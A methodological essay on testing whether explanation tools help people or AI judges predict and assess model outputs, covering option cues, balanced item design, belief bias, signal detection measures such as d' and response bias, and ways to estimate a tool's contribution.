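One remedy is to replace the silly options with plausible ones and repeat the pilot until people choose the true answer about as often as the average wrong one. Another is to keep the options and subtract each item's no-tool rate from its score with the tool. With 50 people in the pilot, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the correction is rough for a single item and more reliable for the average of many. Either way, the main experiment needs a fresh no-tool group, because items that looked hard in the pilot did so partly by luck, and the next group will probably find them easier.

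If the researcher can build several models, a neater solution is to give each of eight models a different one of the eight flaws and show evaluators the same list every time. Evaluators who know nothing about the individual model choose each option with some probability, and these eight probabilities add up to 1. Since each option is right for exactly one model, their average score across the eight models is 12.5%, however strongly they prefer some options. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends a related method, the contrast set, in which two questions differ only in a detail that changes the right answer.

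The wording of the options can also reveal which one is correct. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to answer published tests without seeing the questions, only the options. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, it got 39% right, where chance is 25%. For a harder version, MMLU-Pro, the test's makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, bringing the total to ten. This lowered chance to 10%, but the trained model still got 41% right. On a ten-option test about pictures, it got 51% right without seeing the pictures or the questions.

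Before this training, the same language model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so evaluators new to a test will probably miss many of these cues. They may pick some up if they answer many items with feedback. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that wrong options written by different language models resemble one another and differ from those that people write, so a true answer written by a person may stand out among machine-written alternatives. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* advises having the same author write all the options by the same method.

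Researchers can screen for such cues automatically. The toolkit *BenchMarker* (2026) has three language models answer from the options alone and guess what the question was. It flags an item if they find the right answer but guess the wrong question. If they guess the question correctly, they may have reasoned their way to the answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that this is not always a flaw in the test. Their argument is fair for exams, but when researchers test a tool, the baseline should include any points that evaluators can earn without it, even by reasoning from the options.

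Even with good options, an item may be too easy to show a difference. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) automated a test in which people use reference images to decide which of two pictures strongly activates a unit. Their program often scored close to the maximum, so they made the task harder by choosing pictures that activated the unit less strongly. This also tests whether an explanation holds beyond the most extreme cases.

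### Items on which prior knowledge fails

To stop students from succeeding by giving the right answer themselves, Hase and Bansal chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of those in each class. In a two-class task, someone who always gives the true label then scores exactly 50%. On a random sample, the same person would have scored 81% on the film reviews and 83% on the census records, because those were the models' accuracies. *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (2020) uses the same design with twelve images, three for each combination of true class and model prediction.

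Balancing does not remove all prior knowledge. Let *r* be the share of items that the evaluator answers correctly among those the model got right, and *w* the share among those it got wrong. An evaluator who simply predicts his or her own answer matches the model on a share *r* of its correct outputs and 1 − *w* of its errors. With equal numbers of each, the expected score is

½*r* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½ + ½(*r* − *w*).

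If people and models found different items difficult, *r* and *w* would be equal and the score would be 50%. But an evaluator who is right on 90% of the items the model got right, and on only 50% of those it got wrong, scores 70% without knowing anything about the model. This may partly explain why Hase and Bansal's students scored 62.7% on the film reviews and 70.7% on the census records before they saw explanations, though they had also learned something from examples of the models' predictions. A balanced test therefore still needs a no-tool group.

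Balancing items the target model got right with items it got wrong can also reveal when evaluators ignore the tool. On one set of film reviews, the language models that Poché and colleagues used as evaluators gave the true label almost every time, with or without explanations, although the target model got half the items wrong. Explicitly telling the evaluators to imitate the target model generally lowered their scores. Explanations made the clearest difference on comments labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the evaluators could not rely on knowing the right answer. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra items that the model got wrong and choosing new or difficult tasks.

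Researchers can choose material that evaluators know nothing about, and some have invented domains for this purpose, such as recommending medicines to aliens. But an invented domain also removes the expertise that a doctor would use to interpret an explanation of a real diagnosis. A tool that works only with such expertise would seem less useful than it is.

Hiding the class names is an easier way to limit how much evaluators rely on prior knowledge. If "approve" and "reject" become "Class 1" and "Class 2", evaluators cannot tell which label a good applicant should get until they have seen some examples. But real users know what the labels mean, and an explanation can raise scores just by revealing which label means "approve".

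Synthetic data give the researcher the most control. Schuessler and colleagues created the block animals that Sixt and colleagues later showed their participants, and can make any feature, such as colour or rotation, predict the type of animal as strongly as they like. They aimed for biases that people would find hard to spot from examples alone. Of 30 people who studied a grid of pictures sorted by the model's output, 43% noticed a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias, so a better tool could help many more people notice them. Real photographs are messier, so a method that works on block animals may fail on X-rays.

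### Belief bias and the ranking of explanations

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a well-known experiment that Trippas and colleagues describe, people judged whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. They accepted 92% of believable conclusions, whether or not the logic was valid. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid ones and 8% of the invalid ones. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 later studies with 993 participants and found that believable conclusions made people readier to answer "valid", but on average had almost no effect on their ability to tell valid from invalid arguments.

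In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) looked for a similar bias in tests of explanations. They used models that answer a question by marking words in a short Wikipedia passage. One model was right about 75% of the time. They trained another to follow a strange rule, marking the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurs, and it was right about 15% of the time. They also tested both models on passages with an added sentence designed to mislead models but not people.

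The researchers recruited 123 crowd workers, assigned each to a single condition, and asked them to mark the words the model would choose. Some saw only the question and passage. Others also saw the ten words with the highest importance scores, computed with either plain gradients or integrated gradients. Plain gradients measure how strongly a small change in each word would affect the output. Integrated gradients add up such measurements along a path from a neutral input to the actual text. All participants saw the model's answer after each prediction. The main analysis leaves out each participant's first 15 answers, which counted as training.

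| Model and passage | No highlights | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, original | 45% (46%) | 79% (81%) | 84% (88%) |
| Accurate model, misleading sentence added | 38% (48%) | 49% (60%) | 52% (35%) |
| Last-word model, original | 16% (48%) | 69% (6%) | 58% (22%) |
| Last-word model, misleading sentence added | 12% (34%) | 72% (15%) | 63% (18%) |

The main figures show how often participants predicted the model's answer, and the figures in brackets show how often they gave the true answer. Without highlights, participants predicting the last-word model kept giving the true answer and did not discover its rule, even though they saw the model's actual choice every time. With highlights, most of their predictions were correct.

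In the usual kind of test, which uses the accurate model and original passages, integrated gradients led plain gradients by 5 points. On the last-word model, plain gradients led by 9 to 11 points. A researcher who tested only the accurate model would have recommended the method that did worse when people could not rely on their expectations.

The high scores on the accurate model are also ambiguous. Participants with integrated gradients gave the true answer more often (88%) than the model's answer (84%), so the highlights may have helped them answer the question rather than predict the model. The last-word model distinguishes these explanations because its answer usually differed from the true one.

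A second experiment had similar results. Another 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the one they thought likely to perform better. When choosing between the accurate model and the last-word model, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, but the difference was not significant. The researchers then replaced the last-word model with a mediocre one that made more ordinary mistakes. People were still right 85% of the time with plain gradients, but their accuracy with integrated gradients fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. Half of the comments in that last group were complaints about irrelevant highlighted words.

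The change of ranking in the first experiment disappears when the first 15 answers are included. Plain gradients then do better in all four rows, by 11 to 30 points. González and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to learn from integrated gradients, so which method is better may depend on how much practice users get. Each condition also had only about ten participants, and the significance tests compared averages per question, which does not fully account for differences between people. Still, the gap between the methods was larger on the last-word model in the raw data too, so the choice of model did affect the comparison.

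Participants also saw highlights on the passages they were tested on, and the highlighted words could include the model's answer. Some may have copied it without understanding the last-word rule. Hase and Bansal prevented this in their forward test by explaining different examples from those they tested. González and colleagues object that this makes the task so hard that people rely on their own beliefs instead. A final round on new passages without highlights would have shown whether anyone had learned the rule.

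### Everyday value

Choosing items on which intuition fails can overstate how useful a tool is in practice. Nobody would deploy the last-word model, and a bank whose model is right 90% of the time faces an error in one application in ten, not one in two.

Suppose explanations raise the accuracy of the bank's evaluators by 20 points when the model is wrong and lower it by 3 points when the model is right. A balanced test would show an average gain of 8.5 points. In the bank's normal mix of cases, accuracy would fall by 0.7 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7).

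The solution is to report the two results separately. The bank can then calculate the effect for its own mix of cases, or give errors more weight if missing one is worse than raising a false alarm. Separate results can also show whether raters have become more inclined toward one answer, as they did in Jain and colleagues' study.

This calculation assumes that people treat each kind of item the same way when errors are rare as in a balanced test, which may not be true. Hase and Bansal made sure their students understood that the items were balanced, and someone who expects the model to be wrong half the time will doubt it more readily than a loan officer who sees one error in ten. Testing with the normal mix avoids this problem, but the bank would need about 500 applications instead of 100 to include 50 errors.

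## Accuracy, d-prime and response bias

Suppose the bank asks its loan officers to check the model's decisions, answering yes if a decision looks sound and no if it doesn't. Without explanations, the officers say yes to 70% of the sound decisions and 30% of the unsound ones. With explanations, they say yes to 85% of the sound decisions and 50% of the unsound ones. If 80% of the decisions in the test are sound, accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. If only half are sound, accuracy falls from 70% to 67.5%.

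The officers react to the explanations in the same way in both cases, so the change in accuracy depends on the mix of test items as well as on the tool. Signal detection theory provides two separate measures. D-prime (d') measures how well the officers tell sound decisions from unsound ones, and c measures how far they lean towards yes or no.

### Two curves and a cut-off

Each decision gives an officer an impression of how sound it is. Sound decisions look more convincing on average, but some look doubtful, and some unsound ones look fine. A graph of these impressions, from least to most convincing, shows two overlapping bell curves (normal distributions), with the curve for sound decisions further to the right.

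To turn these graded impressions into a yes or a no, the officer picks a cut-off and says yes to everything above it. A yes to a sound decision is a hit, and a yes to an unsound one is a false alarm. The hit rate *H* is the share of the right-hand curve above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of the left-hand curve above it. Moving the cut-off to the left raises both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to reduce the overlap between the curves.

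To find the distance between the curves, the researcher converts each rate with a function called *z*. This function takes the share of a bell curve's area that lies to the left of a point and returns the point's distance from the peak in standard deviations. Half of the area lies to the left of the peak, so *z*(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the peak, so *z*(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, *z*(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets can calculate *z*, for example with NORM.S.INV in Excel.

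The cut-off lies *z*(*H*) standard deviations below the peak for sound decisions and −*z*(*F*) above the peak for unsound ones. Adding the two distances gives the gap between the peaks:

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2.

A d' of 0 means the officers cannot tell the two kinds of decision apart. A negative c means they are biased towards answering yes.

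| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate *H* | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate *F* | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| *z*(*F*) | −0.52 | 0 |
| *d'* | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.52 |
| Accuracy if 80% are sound | 70% | 78% |
| Accuracy if 50% are sound | 70% | 67.5% |

The explanations moved the officers' cut-off by half a standard deviation but did not move the curves. This shift raises accuracy when more than about 57% of the decisions are sound, and lowers it otherwise. The 78% accuracy is also below the 80% that an officer would score by saying yes to everything.

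The sign convention for c varies, so published values can't be compared safely without checking it. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some researchers omit the minus sign from the formula, which makes c positive for a bias towards yes. In the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) describes c as negative for a bias towards yes but prints a formula that makes it positive.

### Shifts in real evaluators

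The same thing happened in a real experiment. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. The judges saw 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, with and without a text arguing for the answer. When the text was a short justification, average acceptance rose from 76.7% to 87.4% for right answers and from 57.6% to 70.3% for wrong ones. On average, c fell by 0.39 and d' rose by 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the change in d' was −0.16 to 0.26, so the data are consistent with a modest gain or loss in discrimination.

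Accuracy fell by less than two points, which understates how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. If 80% of the answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would have raised accuracy instead, from about 70% to 76%.

Cai and colleagues also attached explanations from other questions. These made all 14 judges more inclined to reject answers, raising c by 0.95 on average, while d' barely changed. Because slightly more than half of the answers were wrong, rejecting more of them raised accuracy. The published rates imply an accuracy of about 61% with these irrelevant explanations, compared with 58.3% with none and just under 57% with the relevant ones. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have ranked the irrelevant explanations first. Using mismatched explanations as placebos also requires caution, because they can introduce a strong response bias.

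In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 participants to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants worked alone, while others got recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but recommendations lowered the response criterion c by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34.

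Participants started with a strong bias towards answering no, with c at about 1.2, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Benk and Miller regard this shift as a hidden bias that the recommendations introduced, but whether it did harm depends on how often the themes were present and how serious each kind of error is. The evidence that d' did not change is also weak, because each person answered only ten questions in training and ten in the test, too few to estimate anyone's d' precisely.

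The two measures can also confirm that an improvement comes from better discrimination. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), researchers taught analysts to recognise AI-generated images, using 50 generated images but only 7 real ones. d' rose by 0.36. The lopsided training could also have made the analysts call more images AI-generated, but the shift in c, at −0.12, was small enough to be chance.

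### Converting between answer formats

In a two-option forced choice, the officer is right whenever the sound decision makes a stronger impression than the unsound one. The difference between the two impressions is *d'* on average, and its standard deviation is √2 because both impressions vary. The expected score is therefore

proportion correct = Φ(*d'*/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of *z* and turns a distance back into a share of the curve. The loan officers would score about 77% both with and without explanations, so a forced-choice test would have shown straight away that their discrimination had not improved.

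With *m* options, the right one has to make a stronger impression than all *m* − 1 wrong ones. If its impression has strength *x*, each wrong option falls below it with probability Φ(*x*), and all of them do with probability Φ(*x*)^(*m*−1). Averaging over every possible *x* gives

proportion correct = ∫ φ(*x* − *d'*) Φ(*x*)^(*m*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of *x*. There is no simple formula for getting from a score back to d' when *m* is greater than two, but free software does it, including the function in R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*.

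The same evaluator, with a d' of 1, gets very different scores in different formats:

| Format | Chance level | Expected score when *d'* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, balanced items, no leaning | 50% | 69% |
| Two options | 50% | 76% |
| Four options | 25% | 55% |
| Eight options | 12.5% | 39% |

A tool tested with two options will therefore look far better than an equally good one tested with eight. Subtracting the chance level doesn't fix this, since the evaluator is 19 points above chance in the first row and 30 in the third.

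Trippas and colleagues tested people with sets of two, three and four arguments, and the scores of 64%, 43% and 38% correspond to d' values of about 0.51, 0.33 and 0.46. People discriminated almost as well with four arguments as with two, even though their raw score was 26 points lower. The lower d' with three arguments may be noise, or the conversion may not fit the task perfectly.

When accuracy is near 100%, a few answers can change d' a lot. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gave three language models four-option factual questions. One model scored 94.5%, which converts to a d' of 2.85, and another scored 97.5%, which converts to 3.31. Near 55%, the same three-point difference would change d' by only about 0.1. If two groups both got nearly everything right, a large difference in d' between them may come from only a few questions.

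The conversion also assumes that all the wrong options are equally plausible, so silly options inflate d' as well as accuracy. In the earlier question about the loan model's flaw, four of the eight options were silly, and people without the tool scored 25%. The formula converts that score to a d' of about 0.55, although these people knew nothing about the model.

### When the two curves differ in width

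The formula for d' assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, d' changes when the cut-off moves, even if the evaluator's impressions stay the same.

*Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two invented people, Tim and John, who try to remember which objects they have seen. Tim recognises 90% of the old objects but also says yes to 50% of the new ones. John recognises 80% and says yes to 15%. Tim has the better memory, but his d' is 1.28 and John's is 1.88 because Tim says yes on weaker evidence. If Tim became more cautious, he would recognise 85% of the old objects with 10% false alarms, which is more hits and fewer false alarms than John, and his d' would be 2.32. In a two-option forced choice, Tim would get 87.8% right and John 78.9%.

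To check for this problem, the researcher can ask for confidence ratings and treat each point on the scale as a possible cut-off. On a six-point scale, the researcher first counts only a 6 as a yes and calculates the hit and false-alarm rates, then counts both 5 and 6, and so on. This produces five pairs of rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each pair gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who makes no errors, and it equals the score the same person would get in a two-option forced choice.

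If the impressions follow bell curves, plotting the rates as *z* values gives a straight line. Its slope is the width of the curve for negative cases divided by the width of the curve for positive cases. If the slope is 1, the standard formula for d' is safe to use. Otherwise, the researcher can use the area under the ROC curve, which is Φ(*a*/√(1 + *s*²)), where *a* is where the line crosses the vertical axis and *s* is its slope.

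In studies of human memory, the slope is typically about 0.8. Cacioli measured how well language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, with some as low as 0.52. If the loan officers' slope were 0.8, moving the cut-off until false alarms rose from 30% to 50% would lower d' from 1.05 to 0.94. With a slope of 0.52, d' would fall to 0.80. The measured d' of 1.04 would therefore mean that the explanations had slightly improved discrimination if the slope were 0.8. A plain yes-or-no test can't show what the slope is, because it provides only one point on the curve per condition.

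Some researchers instead use measures that aren't defined in terms of bell curves, but these have assumptions of their own. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (Son and Bolton, 2025) uses one called A' to rate the explanations of recommender systems. Brady and colleagues consider the assumptions of A' largely untenable, and A' also ranks John above Tim. Brady and colleagues argue that even accuracy assumes a theory, that people either know the answer or have no information at all. That theory predicts straight ROC lines, but most real ones are curved.

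A poor choice of measure can have serious consequences. For decades, researchers compared police line-ups using the ratio of hits to false alarms, and many police departments began showing witnesses one face at a time because it had the better ratio. Brady and colleagues explain that the ratio mostly measures how cautious witnesses are. When researchers switched to ROC curves, they found that showing all the faces together was at least as good. For the loan officers, the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.7, which would make the explanations look harmful.

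### Perfect scores, favoured positions and averages

An officer who says yes to all 25 sound decisions has a hit rate of 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. The usual correction is to count half an error, which makes the hit rate 24.5/25 = 0.98. Similarly, a false-alarm rate of 0 becomes 0.5/25 = 0.02. Another method, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe as possibly more satisfactory, adds 0.5 to the number of hits, 0.5 to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. It does this for every evaluator, not only those with extreme rates. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* used this kind of correction for family doctors who each judged 48 invented patients, because some doctors had no hits or no false alarms.

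Either way, the highest possible d' depends on the length of the test. With the first correction, an evaluator who makes no mistakes has a d' of 3.29 after ten cases of each kind and 5.15 after a hundred. The groups with and without the tool should therefore judge the same number of cases. Wixted adds that if many people have extreme rates, the researcher should fix the test, which may be too easy or too short.

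In forced choice, a preference for one side also lowers accuracy, even when the correct answer appears equally often on each side. Suppose an evaluator with a d' of 1.05 favours the left enough to be correct 89% of the time when the answer is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. The average is 74%, compared with 77% for someone with no preference. A tool that only removed this preference would seem to add three points of discrimination. Treating "left" as the yes answer, calculating *H* and *F* accordingly, and dividing *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) by √2 gives a d' of 1.05 with or without the preference.

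Averaging people's rates before converting them can also distort d'. Wixted describes one participant with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and another with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Their accuracy on balanced items is 84% and 74%, but both have a d' of about 2. Averaging their rates first gives 91% hits and 33% false alarms, for a d' of 1.78. So if a tool makes some evaluators more trusting and others more suspicious, d' calculated from the group's average rates can fall even though nobody has become worse at the task.

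Calculating d' for each person and then averaging is safer, provided that everyone has judged enough cases. If they haven't, a multilevel regression, which *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) recommends, can analyse all the answers together while allowing for differences between people. The regression predicts each yes-or-no answer from whether the case is positive, whether the evaluator had the tool, and the interaction between the two. In a probit regression, which works in *z* units, the coefficient of the interaction is the tool's effect on d'. A similar analysis in the study of family doctors needed no correction for extreme rates.

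### When accuracy is the better measure

Accuracy is still the right measure for an employer if the test has the same mix of cases as the workplace, both kinds of error are equally harmful, and people behave as they would at work. A bank that wants its officers to make as many correct decisions as possible doesn't benefit from a higher d' if the number of correct decisions stays the same.

Discrimination can improve while accuracy falls. Cacioli raised the temperature setting of language models, which makes their output more random, and one model's share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Over the same range, its confidence became a better guide to which of its answers were right, so the area under the ROC curve rose. Reporting only the area would have hidden the drop in accuracy.

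A change in bias can also be a benefit. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items towards the end of a shift, usually because their cut-off has moved rather than because they see less well. A tool that moved the cut-off back would help the factory without changing d'. Radiologists have changed their cut-off deliberately, examining all images with a low cut-off for suspicion and then re-examining the suspicious ones with a high one.

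The best cut-off depends on how common each kind of case is and what the errors cost. In the formula that Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use, an ideal decision-maker says yes when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a positive case as from a negative one, where

β = (share of negative cases / share of positive cases) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

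If the curves are equally wide, this puts the cut-off at *c* = ln(β)/*d'*.

If 80% of the loan decisions are sound and both errors are equally serious, the best values are β = 0.25 and c = −1.32. The explanations moved the officers' c from 0 to −0.52, which is in the right direction but not far enough. Even with the ideal cut-off, the officers would be right only about 82% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who approved everything.

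Now suppose that letting an unsound decision through costs the bank four times as much as questioning a sound one. β is then 1, so the best value of c is 0, which was the officers' value before they saw explanations. Per 100 decisions, they then questioned 24 sound ones and let 6 unsound ones through, for a total cost of 24 + 4 × 6 = 48. With explanations, they question 12 sound ones and let 10 unsound ones through, which raises accuracy by eight points but also raises the total cost to 12 + 4 × 10 = 52.

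A simple change to the instructions can also produce a gain that comes only from bias. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers asked language models to tell AI-written texts from human ones and varied one sentence in the instructions, which stated the share of texts that were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changed c by an average of 1.19, more than twice the shift in the loan example. It changed d' by an average of only 0.14, in no consistent direction. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a similar result in people, where the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors affected their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Before paying for explanations that make its officers more trusting, the bank should test whether telling them that 80% of the decisions are sound would produce the same gain.

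### Which measure to report

The choice of measure depends on the question and the format of the test:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the tool help evaluators tell cases apart? Yes-or-no test | *d'* and *c*, calculated for each person or by regression |
| The same question, with confidence ratings | Area under the ROC curve |
| The same question, with forced choice | Proportion correct, after checking for favoured positions |
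| How does the result compare with a test that had a different number of options? | *d'*, converted from each score |
| Will the tool improve decisions in a particular workplace? | Accuracy or total cost, with that workplace's mix of cases |

Brady and colleagues advise researchers who can design a new test to use forced choice or confidence ratings, which avoid most of these difficulties. If only yes-or-no data exist, they recommend d' as the default.

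Whatever the main measure, researchers should publish the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, with and without the tool, along with the number of cases behind each. Readers can use these to calculate d' and c, or to work out accuracy for their own mix of cases. They can also use the two rates to correct results scored by an imperfect judge. For example, an AI judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones will accept 60% of the answers from a model that is right half the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to recover the model's true accuracy from the two rates, which is impossible with only the judge's overall accuracy.

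## Estimating the tool's contribution from two scores

Suppose the bank asks evaluators which of two loan applications the model rejected. Evaluators without explanations are right 70% of the time, and a comparable group with explanations is right 78% of the time. Neither group favours the left or the right, so the improvement is not a change in response bias. Researchers can still turn these two scores into at least four measures of what the explanations added:

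| Index | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 78 − 70 | 8 points |
| Normalized gain | (78 − 70)/(100 − 70) | 0.27 |
| Difference in *d'* | 1.09 − 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Strength of the tool alone | √(1.09² − 0.74²) | *d'* = 0.80, or 71% correct |

If there is a placebo group, its score can take the place of the 70%.

The difference means eight more right answers per 100 questions, and it requires no theory of how evaluators think. Normalized gain compares the improvement with the room for improvement:

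normalized gain = (score with the tool − score without it) / (1 − score without it).

When the task is to predict a model's outputs, Mayne and colleagues call this normalized simulatability gain. It is 1 if the tool leads to perfect scores, 0 if it makes no difference and negative if it lowers them. Here the explanations removed 8 of 30 errors, so the gain is about 0.27.

If evaluators either know an answer or toss a coin, normalized gain is the fraction of unknown cases that the explanations settled. At 70% accuracy, evaluators know 40 answers in 100, and at 78% they know 56. The explanations therefore settled 16 of the 60 cases that evaluators didn't know, which is again 27%. Lucky guesses halve both the gain (8 points for 16 cases) and the room for improvement (30 points for 60 cases), so their effect cancels out in the ratio.

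Normalized gain becomes unstable when evaluators already do well without the tool, because its denominator is then small. With 470 independent answers per group, a normalized gain of 0.27 has a margin of error of about 0.16 if the no-tool score is 70%, and 0.31 if it is 90%. Averaging the normalized gains of individual evaluators can also reverse the sign of the result. If a tool raises one person's score from 50% to 75% and lowers another's from 90% to 80%, their normalized gains are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. Yet their average score rose from 70% to 77.5%, a normalized gain of 0.25. Averaging the scores first is safer. The formula also assumes that 100% is attainable, but it isn't when a model answers the same question differently on different occasions, as two of Mayne and colleagues' models did.

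To find the difference in *d'*, the researcher converts each score with *d'* = √2 × *z*(score), the inverse of the forced-choice formula, and subtracts. To estimate how good the explanations were as evidence from this difference, the researcher needs a model of how evaluators combine the explanations with what they already know.

### The tool as a second source of evidence

Perception researchers have long faced a similar problem. Someone who sees and hears a ball land can judge where it landed better than someone who only hears it, and how much better depends on how reliable each sense is. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) works through fourteen models of how people might combine two such sources, or cues. In the loan test, the cues are the evaluator's prior knowledge and the explanation.

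Each cue gives the evaluator an impression of how likely an application is to be the rejected one. Let *k* be the *d'* that evaluators achieve with their knowledge alone, and *t* the *d'* they would achieve with the tool alone. Each impression varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator gives them weights *v* and *w* and adds them up. The average gap between rejected and approved applications is then *vk* + *wt*. If the random errors in the two impressions are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √(*v*² + *w*²). Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the *d'* for both cues together:

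*b* = (*vk* + *wt*)/√(*v*² + *w*²).

This is largest when the evaluator weights each cue in proportion to its *d'*. Putting *v* = *k* and *w* = *t* into the formula gives *b* = √(*k*² + *t*²), so the squared *d'* values add:

*b*² = *k*² + *t*².

The test gives *k* = 0.74 and *b* = 1.09, so *t* = √(1.09² − 0.74²), or about 0.80. People with the explanations but no prior knowledge would be right Φ(0.80/√2) = 71% of the time. Because *t* is close to *k*, the explanations were about as informative as what the evaluators already knew about lending.

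Independence is often unrealistic, however. The explanation and the evaluator both rely on the facts in the application, so a large but irrelevant debt might mislead them both. If the errors correlate at ρ, the best possible combination has

*b*² = (*k*² + *t*² − 2ρ*kt*)/(1 − ρ²),

and solving for the tool gives

*t* = ρ*k* + √((1 − ρ²)(*b*² − *k*²)).

With ρ = 0.3, *t* is about 0.99 and the tool alone would score 76%. The tool has to be better than in the independent case because part of what it conveys repeats what evaluators already knew. With ρ = −0.3, which would mean the explanations tend to help most where common sense fails, the tool alone would score 65%.

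The formula also shows why a tool's strength differs from its contribution. A tool with *t* = ρ*k* adds nothing, because the evaluator already knows everything useful in it. If ρ is 0.8, explanations that merely restate common sense could score 66% on their own and leave evaluators at exactly the 70% they score without them.

### Why the indices disagree

Suppose a second bank tests a different tool on more knowledgeable evaluators, whose score rises from 90% to 92.7%. The normalized gain is 0.27, the same as for the first bank, so by that index the tools are tied. The first bank's tool ranks higher on the other two measures, because the second bank's gain in points is only a third as large and its difference in *d'* is 0.24, compared with 0.35. But if the cues are independent and evaluators combine them as well as possible, the second bank's tool is stronger and would score 75% alone.

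It helps to hold the tool fixed and change the evaluators. The next table assumes a tool with a *d'* of 0.80, combined in the best way with increasing amounts of prior knowledge:

| Score without the tool | Score with the tool | Normalized gain | Difference in *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.5% | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 73.3% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 78.0% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 84.5% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
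| 90% | 91.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The same explanations raise scores by 21 points among people with no prior knowledge and by 2 points among experts. Normalized gain falls less steeply than the other indices from the first group to the second, but it still falls by more than half, so a low normalized gain among experts is weak evidence that the tool is poor.

This does not make the cue model right and normalized gain wrong. Each index fits a different account of how evaluators use the tool, and each account implies a different score for the first bank's explanations on their own:

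| How evaluators use the tool | Implied score with the tool alone |
|---|---|
| They add up two impressions, and all random error enters after that | 60% |
| They know some answers from each source and guess the rest | 63% |
| They combine two independent impressions in the best way | 71% |
| They do the same, but the errors correlate at 0.3 | 76% |
| They ignore their own knowledge and follow the tool | 78% |

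The top row corresponds to the difference in *d'*. If evaluators make random errors only in their final judgement, and not in reading the application or the explanation, *d'* values add without squaring. Jones considers the extreme form of this model implausible for the senses, because the brain would need a perfect representation of both cues. The second row corresponds to normalized gain. If a tool settled 27% of cases and coin tosses decided the rest, 63% of the answers would be right.

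A researcher cannot tell from two scores which row is correct. Jones shows that quite different strategies often produce similar values of *d'*, and that measurement error hides much of the difference between them. Distinguishing people who use only one cue from people who make a separate decision from each cue would take at least 400 trials, or seven people with 50 trials each. The researcher also cannot work out ρ from the scores, because a disappointing result could come from correlated errors or from poor weighting.

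### When evaluators combine the cues badly

The cue model assumes that evaluators make the best use of both sources, which they may not do when a tool is new. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, researchers taught people to use an unfamiliar visual cue to depth. After brief training, most people took account of how reliable the new cue was, but only half benefited from combining it with a familiar one. Participants combined two familiar cues optimally. Explanations are an unfamiliar cue for most evaluators, so the 71% may reflect their inexperience as much as the explanations.

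Some evaluators may stop thinking for themselves once they see an explanation. If they would score 70% on their own and 65% by just following the explanations, following them lowers their score by five points. Combining the explanations well with their own judgment would have raised it to 74%. The cue formula gives no answer here, because it requires the square root of a negative number. A fall in scores shows that people used the tool badly or that it misled them, but not that it was uninformative.

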